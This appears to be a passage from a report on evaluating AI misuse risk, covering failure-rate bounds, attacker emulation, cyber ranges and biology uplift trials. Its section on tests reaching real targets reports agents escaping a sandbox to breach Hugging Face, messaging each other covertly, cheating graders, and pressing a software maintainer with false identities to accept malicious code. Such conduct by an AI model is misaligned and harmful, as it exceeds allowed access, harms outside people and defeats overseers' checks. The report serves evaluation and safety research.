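A factor of ten is a wide margin, yet the 28 percent of forecasts outside it must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, since the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Most of the probabilities were so small, however, that even these errors were small in absolute terms. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, to save computing time. A smaller, more realistic experiment counted any answer containing a key piece of information. In that experiment, the method was right 75 percent of the time about whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

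The method did worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user messages that had been flagged as toxic, and tried to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Offensive language is a much milder problem than weapons advice, but these messages came from real people, whereas a model wrote the requests in the original study.

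Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons forecasts can be too low. The highest scores may curve upwards rather than follow a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare and especially risky kind of request. To illustrate the second problem, they built an example in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Extending a line through 44 ordinary attempts gives little information about such attacks.

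### When an attacker chooses the requests

All three methods assume that the tests come from the same distribution as real use, so that each kind of request is about as common in the tests as it will be after release. Kaur shows that without some link between the two distributions, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Suppose that one way of asking always gets dangerous help, but only one in ten million ordinary requests takes that form. Three thousand tests drawn from ordinary use would almost certainly miss it, and it would hardly matter to ordinary users. But an attacker who discovered it could use it every time and tell others. The 0.1 percent bound would still be correct for ordinary requests, but it wouldn't apply to the attacker's requests.

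Accidents are easier to handle because ordinary users aren't looking for the model's weak points. Their requests next month will probably resemble last month's, apart from changes in what people use the model for. An attacker's requests, however, depend on where the model is weak. If the hospital team's model helps with only one of the thirty cells in the grid, a random test has about a 3 percent chance of landing on it, but a competent criminal group would try to find that cell and keep using it. A coverage evaluation can therefore provide much better evidence that ordinary users will rarely encounter a failure than that attackers will rarely find one.

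Good-Turing has the same limitation. Böhme notes that the guarantees for a fuzzer hold only for inputs that the fuzzer could generate. They cover an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer, but may not cover a better-equipped one. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt to the model, and say real attackers may adapt. In their password example, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from the other families. When they did this, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

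Making the tests resemble real use on average doesn't solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two sets of requests can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme cases.

The choice of request matters less if the model lacks the necessary skill altogether, since no wording would supply it. But a clean run doesn't establish that the skill is missing. Kaur points out that when success is rare, a model that could give dangerous help under the right conditions is almost as likely to pass as one that never could.

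### Getting closer to real attacks

One remedy is to draw tests from recorded attacks. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't prove that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Developers can use their own logs, but logs tend to overrepresent attacks that somebody noticed, and they are of little use for predicting what people will try once a more capable model is available. For the most severe harms, there may be hardly any attempts to sample.

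Another precaution is to calculate a bound for each cell of the grid. If the hospital team divides its 3,000 clean tests equally among thirty cells, each cell gets 100, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3 percent for each. For 95 percent confidence that all thirty bounds hold, each must rise to about 6 percent. That is much weaker than the 0.1 percent bound from pooling all the tests, but more relevant when an attacker can choose the cell. It still doesn't cover an attacker who uses an unusual request within a cell or a method that isn't on the grid.

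Researchers can also measure rare outputs more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers, then corrects the estimate for the steering. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a technique from statistical physics and suggests using its estimates as inputs to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. Both methods help estimate the risk of a given request, but testers still have to think of the request.

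Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that the highest scores follow the forecast line more closely. This reduced the squared error in the password example by a factor of about 60. Their training can allow for differences between the tests and real use, but only if they have examples of the real requests, and they wouldn't have those for a new kind of attack. They also warn that a model could learn to lower its scores without becoming safer.

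The most direct approach is to search for the worst case, by optimising prompts or by having skilled people attack the model and learn from each attempt. Jones and colleagues caution that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by covering the wrong cases or stopping too early. How much reassurance a clean result gives therefore depends on how good the search was.

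Kaur illustrates this with a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign does not succeed, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Lowering the odds as much with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if the prompts produced a failure in 0.1 percent of tests on a dangerous model and half as often on an acceptable one. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, an unsuccessful attempt would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate how often a campaign detects a real danger, testers can run it on a model known to have the capability. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report the result.

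A campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains hundreds of prompts, because each attempt builds on the last. A lab could apply the rule of three to whole campaigns. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 as the number of clean trials needed to bound a rate below 10 percent. If 29 independent groups tried to break into the replica hospital with the model's help and all failed, the lab could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in ten such groups would succeed. Lowering that bound to one in a hundred would take 299 groups. The bound would apply only to attackers with similar skills, money and time, so the lab would have to choose carefully which attackers to imitate.

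## How does an evaluation choose and imitate an attacker?

Testers begin an adversary emulation by picking an attacker. They then write the actor profile, take a plan from records of real attacks, build a realistic setting, run the attempt, and score how far it got and what resources it used.

The most informative attacker to imitate is usually one who is not quite able to cause the harm without the model. A foreign intelligence service could probably break into the hospital without the model, so its success would show little about uplift. A teenager with no money and only a weekend to spare might fail even with it. The small criminal group is somewhere between the two.

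*CyScenarioBench*, a set of simulated attacks from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, distinguishes attackers by how they would use a model. People with little security knowledge would leave the planning and troubleshooting to the model. Junior practitioners would use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, experts would use it to work faster, and state teams would build it into their own systems. Irregular concentrates on the people with the least knowledge because a model could let them carry out attacks they couldn't attempt before.

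Each entry in the actor profile then determines something about the test:

| Entry in the profile | The hospital criminals | What it determines in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | One of three people can write simple programs | Who takes part, or how much guidance the model gets |
| Money | A few thousand dollars | How much computing the model can use |
| Time | Two months | When the attempt ends |
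| Tools | The usual security software | What the testers install beforehand |
| Access to the model | An ordinary paid account | Whether the developer's safeguards are on |

Testers often depart from the last row and switch the safeguards off to measure the model's full ability. The result then applies to an attacker who has found a way around the safeguards, and may overstate what the criminals could do with an ordinary account.

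### The design basis threat

Nuclear security has a long-established version of the actor profile, called the design basis threat. It describes the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to stop, including their numbers, training, weapons and vehicles, and whether they have help from an insider. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets this profile and keeps the details secret. Plant operators design their defences to meet it, and mock attackers test each power plant at least once every three years.

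The profile also limits the operator's duty. American plants don't have to defend themselves against an attack by an enemy state; that defense is the government's job. An AI developer could similarly state, before any testing, which attackers its safety claim covers.

A profile can become outdated, and the Commission strengthened its own after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This problem is worse for AI evaluators because a model, unlike a nuclear plant, might make attackers more skilled. Evaluators therefore have to describe what the attackers can do without the model and test what they can do with it.

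### Plans from past attacks

The main public source for the plan is ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' techniques. It groups them under 14 tactics, which are an intruder's aims during an attack, such as getting in, moving from one machine to another (lateral movement) or stealing data. Each technique has an identification number. The hospital team could look up the techniques of groups that have held hospitals to ransom and drop any that the profile rules out. Incident reports would help the team put the rest in order.

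Irregular follows a similar procedure for CyScenarioBench. Its staff study real incidents, identify the attackers' decisions and the constraints they faced, and turn these into attack trees, which show the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. They then build new networks that resemble those of real organisations, so that a model can't succeed by remembering a published solution.

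Other researchers have copied particular attacks. Anthropic describes a study in which six models attacked ten simulated networks, including one that replicated the Equifax data breach in detail. With a toolkit called Incalmo, all six at least partly succeeded on the Equifax network. A well-known breach provides a realistic attack plan, but accounts of it may have been in the models' training data.

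### What banned accounts reveal

An AI developer can also learn about attackers from the accounts it bans. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, covering all 14 tactics. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

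Most of these people used the model to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 people, 560 used it to develop malware and only 54 used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 to 56 percent. Better detection may explain part of that increase.

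The number of techniques an actor used was a poor guide to skill or risk. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which summarises the same analysis, reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in scores.

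The clearest example is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts because the attackers had built software around the model that let it carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next, with people intervening at only a few points. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to extend the catalogue.

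These findings have some weaknesses. Anthropic designed the risk score, and because the score includes the model's contribution, a highly automated attack will tend to rank high. The argument about orchestration also relies heavily on one campaign. Guru and colleagues have no comparable data from before attackers had AI, so they can't show that counting techniques worked better then. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activities it could describe in detail, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented.

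Even so, the analysis is a reason not to copy profiles directly from past attackers. Suppose the hospital team reads that groups with one weak programmer rarely get beyond the first machine, and so leaves lateral movement out of the plan. The team would be assuming that the model doesn't help with lateral movement, which is one of the things it needs to test. The profile should also specify what software the attackers can build or obtain to run the model, since this may matter more than their own skill. Past attacks are still a good guide to what criminals want and where they start, but they are less reliable for the steps in between, so it makes sense to let the model or the human participants choose those steps themselves.

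### Whether attackers would use the skill

Even a realistic attacker profile doesn't show how many such attackers there are or whether they would use the model. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that cyber evaluators often treat success on a test as direct evidence of risk. A full risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A capability test identifies a hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate by showing how reliably the model performs the task.

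The rest of that estimate depends on whether attackers adopt the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect them to do so if it saves money, lets them target many more victims, requires little expertise, or helps them get past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many people it enables to attack who couldn't before.

The main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though studies had shown that language models write effective phishing e-mails and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop that it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. Something other than writing the e-mails probably limited the criminals.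 Researchers may also have tested the wrong skill, since one theory is that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested models on 100 technical questions an attacker might ask a chat assistant. The models usually complied, and their answers were moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate this use as only a moderate risk because it gives attackers limited advantages.

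The evidence on adoption has changed since then. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts show that many attackers now use models, and the espionage campaign shows that at least one well-resourced group found them worth using. Among the banned accounts, malware development was the most common use and lateral movement was the strongest sign of high risk. The 100 questions may sound like an attacker's, but none of them falls under lateral movement or the tactic that includes malware development.

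If a model breaks into a replica hospital, that doesn't show how many criminals will try the same thing, and benchmarks have the same limitation. But a developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait for adoption data, because most of it arrives after release. For the most severe harms, a single attacker could be enough, so it's only slightly reassuring if most criminals aren't interested. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend including economic measures in evaluations, which an emulation can do well. Evaluators can compare the cost of a successful attempt with what the attackers in the profile could afford.

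### Building the setting and keeping score

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built some of the most widely reported simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains how a cyber range differs from a simpler hacking exercise. The machines should closely represent the systems of interest, success should involve more than finding a piece of hidden text, and the network should be complicated enough that the model has to backtrack and use what it learns in one part of the network in another.

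CyScenarioBench adds simulated employees, who vary in how easily they fall for deception, and monitoring tools that respond to the intruder. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* instead uses real phones, routers, databases and other software, with their usual protections left on wherever possible. For each challenge, Irregular fixes the system, the objective, and the model's starting position, tools and budget. It doesn't plant flaws or suggest a route, so the model has to plan its own attack.

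An attempt can take hours, and recording only a pass or fail would discard much of the information it produces. AISI can count completed steps on some of its ranges because its engineers laid out the route in advance. Irregular can't count steps when there is no set route, so it places markers that show partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser shouldn't be able to detect which apps are installed. If a model with access only through the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

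Realistic tests are expensive to build. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder cyber benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against governments. Testers also told Axios that they sometimes get only days with a new model instead of weeks. FrontierCyber avoids buying flaws by letting models look for them, but the difficulty of a challenge changes once a vendor repairs a flaw or news of it spreads. Irregular therefore compares models only if they faced the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

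### What the simulated attacks found

Models improved very quickly on these tests during 2026. The table gives one of the strongest results on each:

| Test | Target | Result | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Small company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts | No active defenders |
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Network with industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | No active defenders |
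| Zero Energy (AISI) | Company network with stronger security controls | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 attempts | No active defenders |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Multi-stage attacks based on real incidents | GPT-6 Astra: 59% average success | Monitoring tools that respond |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Real software and devices | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 challenges | Built-in protections |

AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and performance was still improving as the model approached that limit.

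AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model did better a few weeks later. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to finish Cooling Tower. Each version made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that network.

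These two ranges are easier than a real attack. As AISI explains, the model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to deceive an employee or break in from outside. Nobody is defending the network, it has no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would normally trigger an alert. For the hospital team, a success would show what might happen if the criminals got in and nobody noticed them.

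AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times and that an infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth attempt. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least about 78 percent on this range.

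Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. At that price, the hospital criminals could pay for 40 runs with $2,000, so money would hardly limit them. They would still have to get around the model's safeguards, which AISI had switched off, and deal with any security staff. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start.

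Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similarly rapid progress. On CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 long scenarios. On FrontierCyber, the number of solved challenges rose from 34 to 86. While attempting these, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which Irregular is reporting to the vendors. Neither model solved a challenge in the "Elite" category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

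Irregular's categories are a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the challenges Irregular labelled easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Irregular has to estimate difficulty before anyone knows how to solve a challenge, so the lack of success in the Elite category is weaker evidence of a limit than it would be if the difficulty ratings were reliable.

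Avoiding detection may still be a weak point for these models. On Irregular's set of short, separate tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent for network attacks and for software flaws, but only 52 percent for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. AISI's published ranges barely test evasion because nobody monitors them for attacks. Irregular has suggested adding challenges in which the model must avoid triggering alerts, and AISI plans to add active defences.

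### When a test reaches real targets

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit flawed software to retrieve hidden text. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had no direct internet access, and the filters used for customers were off. But the agents could install software through a service that OpenAI ran internally. They found previously unknown flaws in this service, used them to reach the internet, and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the benchmark.

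OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem partly to the tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and the agents rarely gave up. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed.

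OpenAI also missed chances to stop them. An internal team had noticed an agent gaining internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how serious this was. OpenAI had software that monitored models' reasoning in other settings, but wasn't running it on these evaluations. When OpenAI tested the software afterwards, it found that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

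AISI had a different kind of incident later that month. It had deliberately given agents open internet access because a real attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of these runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

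In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

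Both incidents suggest that evaluators should plan for agents that try to leave the test. OpenAI's incident shows that cutting off direct internet access isn't enough if agents can reach another service that is connected to the internet, so that service needs the same scrutiny as the outer boundary. Evaluators also can't rely on telling a model that everything is simulated. Anthropic found four incidents in which an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

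AISI's case is harder because the internet access was meant to make the test more realistic. An agent that can't download ordinary tools may fail for reasons that wouldn't stop a criminal. AISI's answer is to control network access more precisely and require a justification for any access. For example, a hospital range could include copies of the websites and tools the agent needs, and simulated employees for it to deceive. This would be less realistic, but the agent couldn't send anything to anyone outside the test.

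Some precautions reduce realism only slightly, if at all. Evaluators can check that each task has a solution and let the agent stop if it can't find one. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions implied that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this error. Evaluators can also state which targets are off limits. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid social engineering outside the test. Such limits can be realistic, since a criminal group after one hospital's records would have little reason to want its agent to attack unrelated projects. OpenAI found that using the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Evaluators who adopt such instructions should check that the instructions don't also lower the model's score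 on the intended attack. A person or a reliable automated system also needs to watch the agents during the test and be able to stop them.

The incidents also raise doubts about scores. Most of the OpenAI agents had already obtained the text they needed by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader also checked how they got it. OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't check this, so it would have counted the cheating as success. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An emulation therefore needs to record both whether and how the attacker reached the objective.

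The ranges don't show what models can do against live systems with people defending them, but the Hugging Face breach provides some evidence. The agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data before Hugging Face's security team stopped them. OpenAI concludes that the abilities seen in simulations carry over to the real world. But the breach was not a controlled test. Many agents had pooled their computing power without a set budget, so the breach doesn't show how often a criminal group with a few thousand dollars would succeed.

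## What do trials with human participants measure?

Evaluators need people to play the criminals to learn how often a criminal group would succeed and how much of that success would be due to the model. The hospital team's comparison of groups with and without the model is an uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to use the model or to join a control group without it, because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or determined than people who don't.

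Most published trials are about biology. A model can now attack a replica computer network by itself, but a biological project still involves laboratory work that a person usually has to do.

### Who takes part and what they may use

The actor profile determines whom the researchers recruit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial tested whether models could help beginners, so the researchers recruited people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes trials with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. Results for beginners may not apply to trained biologists, who can ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes.

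The control group's tools matter just as much. Its members are usually allowed to search the internet but not to use AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including search engines' AI summaries, on participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, but widespread cheating would make uplift look smaller than it is.

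Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. Reflection, another AI developer, instead compared its model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. In the trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices wrote plans with the help of one model or the other. This comparison helps show whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk, but not how much either model improves on a search engine. The trial was small, and its result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it.

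Researchers must also avoid teaching participants how to cause harm. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial in which each of five written tasks concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the laboratory tasks unrelated to one another. This made the trial less realistic, since participants never had to combine the steps into a complete project. They also didn't have to obtain supplies or set up a laboratory.

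Laboratory work is fairly easy to score. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, staff measured each sample against a fixed standard without knowing which group it came from. Written work requires more judgment. OpenAI asked outside experts to grade answers from 1 to 10 without telling them whether a model had helped. An answer that missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task, because the project would already have failed.

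### Differences, ratios and odds

If 5 percent of criminal groups reach the hospital's patient records without the model and 15 percent reach them with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or threefold as a ratio. Researchers sometimes report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the odds ratio here is (0.15/0.85) ÷ (0.05/0.95), or about 3.4.

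A rise in the success rate from 5 to 15 percent is threefold, and so is a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. If a thousand groups tried, the first would mean 100 more successful attacks and the second would mean two more. A ratio on its own can therefore make a small risk look large. It also cannot be calculated if nobody in the control group succeeds, which often happens with difficult tasks.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some apply the word to any improvement in human performance, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next.

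### Why small trials miss real effects

If the true success rates are p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, the number of participants needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value of z₁ depends on the risk researchers accept of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and z₂ on the chance they want of detecting a real one. By convention, these are 5 percent and 80 percent, which makes z₁ 1.96 and z₂ 0.84. For a rise from 5 to 15 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01, or 138 after rounding up.

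The hospital team tests groups of three, and each group counts as one participant because its members work together. The team would need 276 groups, or 828 people, for two months.

A trial with only ten groups using the model and ten without it would almost certainly miss an increase in the true success rate from 5 to 15 percent. Even if no control group succeeded, at least four of the ten groups with the model would have to succeed for a standard exact test to count the difference as significant. Only about 3 percent of such trials would give a significant result.

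Smaller effects require far more people, as does a stricter limit on false alarms. The formula is only approximate for the smallest groups:

| Success rate without and with the model | People per group, 5% false-alarm risk | People per group, 0.5% false-alarm risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 733 |
| 5% and 15% | 138 | 233 |
| 5% and 25% | 47 | 79 |
| 5% and 50% | 12 | 20 |

Many early trials were very small. The overview in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a 2024 trial with 15 teams and laboratory trials with eight and ten people, none of which established an effect. Small trials can also exaggerate uplift, because only an unusually large difference can be distinguished from chance. The same overview lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for its Claude Sonnet 4, with no measure of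 uncertainty.

A trial can use fewer people if it grades their work on a scale instead of recording only success or failure. If the model raises the average score by one standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, 16 people per group are enough to detect it. This is a good reason to use graded plans, provided that a higher-scoring plan would bring someone closer to causing harm.

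Sources also disagree about which mistake to guard against. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends the 0.5 percent limit for new claims that AI caused an effect, partly because many published findings in other fields have failed to replicate. OpenAI points out that in a safety evaluation, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm. The stricter limit makes sense before announcing a new effect, but a developer choosing safeguards should pay more attention to the largest effect consistent with the data.

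Researchers calculate a 95 percent confidence interval by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated trials. If the interval runs from a slight reduction to a fivefold increase, the result is not statistically significant, but it offers little reassurance because the true effect could be a large increase.

### The main trials

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial besides those by OpenAI, Anthropic and Active Site. The trial tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer.

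| Trial | Participants | Work | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written answers, about 3 hours | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students; not significant | None in the text |
| Zhang and colleagues, several models from 2025 | 57 novices | Problems on a computer, up to 13 hours each | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
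| Hong and colleagues, several models from 2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory work, 8 weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | Written laboratory plan, up to 16 hours | 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18 with the model; significantly better plans than without it | None in the text |

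OpenAI's trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it illustrates two methodological problems. The biologists used a helpful-only version of GPT-4, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to bypass its refusals. The larger gain among biologists could therefore come from their expertise, the version they used, or both. OpenAI also tested many outcomes and set a stricter standard for significance, since one outcome in twenty would otherwise look significant by chance. OpenAI reported that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome tested.

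Anthropic's biologists wrote plans for a demanding, published laboratory procedure. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Plans written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, substantially fewer than the 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Even the best plan had two critical errors, so none would have worked as written.

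The differences between models are less certain than the difference between participants who used a model and the control group. Participants in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 errors with Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than participants who later used Opus 4.6. This doesn't show that the older model was more helpful, because the earlier participants had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours of work, and each group had only ten people.

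In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it.

Active Site's trial is the largest so far in a laboratory. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions, without instructions from staff. They learned to measure small volumes of liquid, measure genetic material and carry out three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. The model group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

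Four of 77 people in the model group and five of 76 in the control group completed the core tasks. If one more person had succeeded with models and one fewer without, the model group would have had the higher success rate. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so a rise of 15 points is unlikely, but a doubling of the success rate is still possible.

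Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes, and chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 19 percent of participants would succeed without models and 40 percent with them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a survey of 30 people with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. On average, they forecast that 12 percent would succeed without models and 27 percent with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

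There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the model group, 69 percent managed to grow cells to the required standard, compared with 55 percent of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that combined all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

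### Good answers and failed experiments

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the laboratory trial with the one by Zhang and colleagues and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two trials used many of the same models, so differences between models are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

The gap is less certain than the headline figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Starting from 5 percent accuracy, their interval corresponds to a 2.4- to 5.3-fold increase. The laboratory interval reaches 2.6, so the two overlap slightly. The participants and tasks also differed.

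The obvious explanation for a gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing laboratory work. Participants in both groups of Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show what a procedure should look like.

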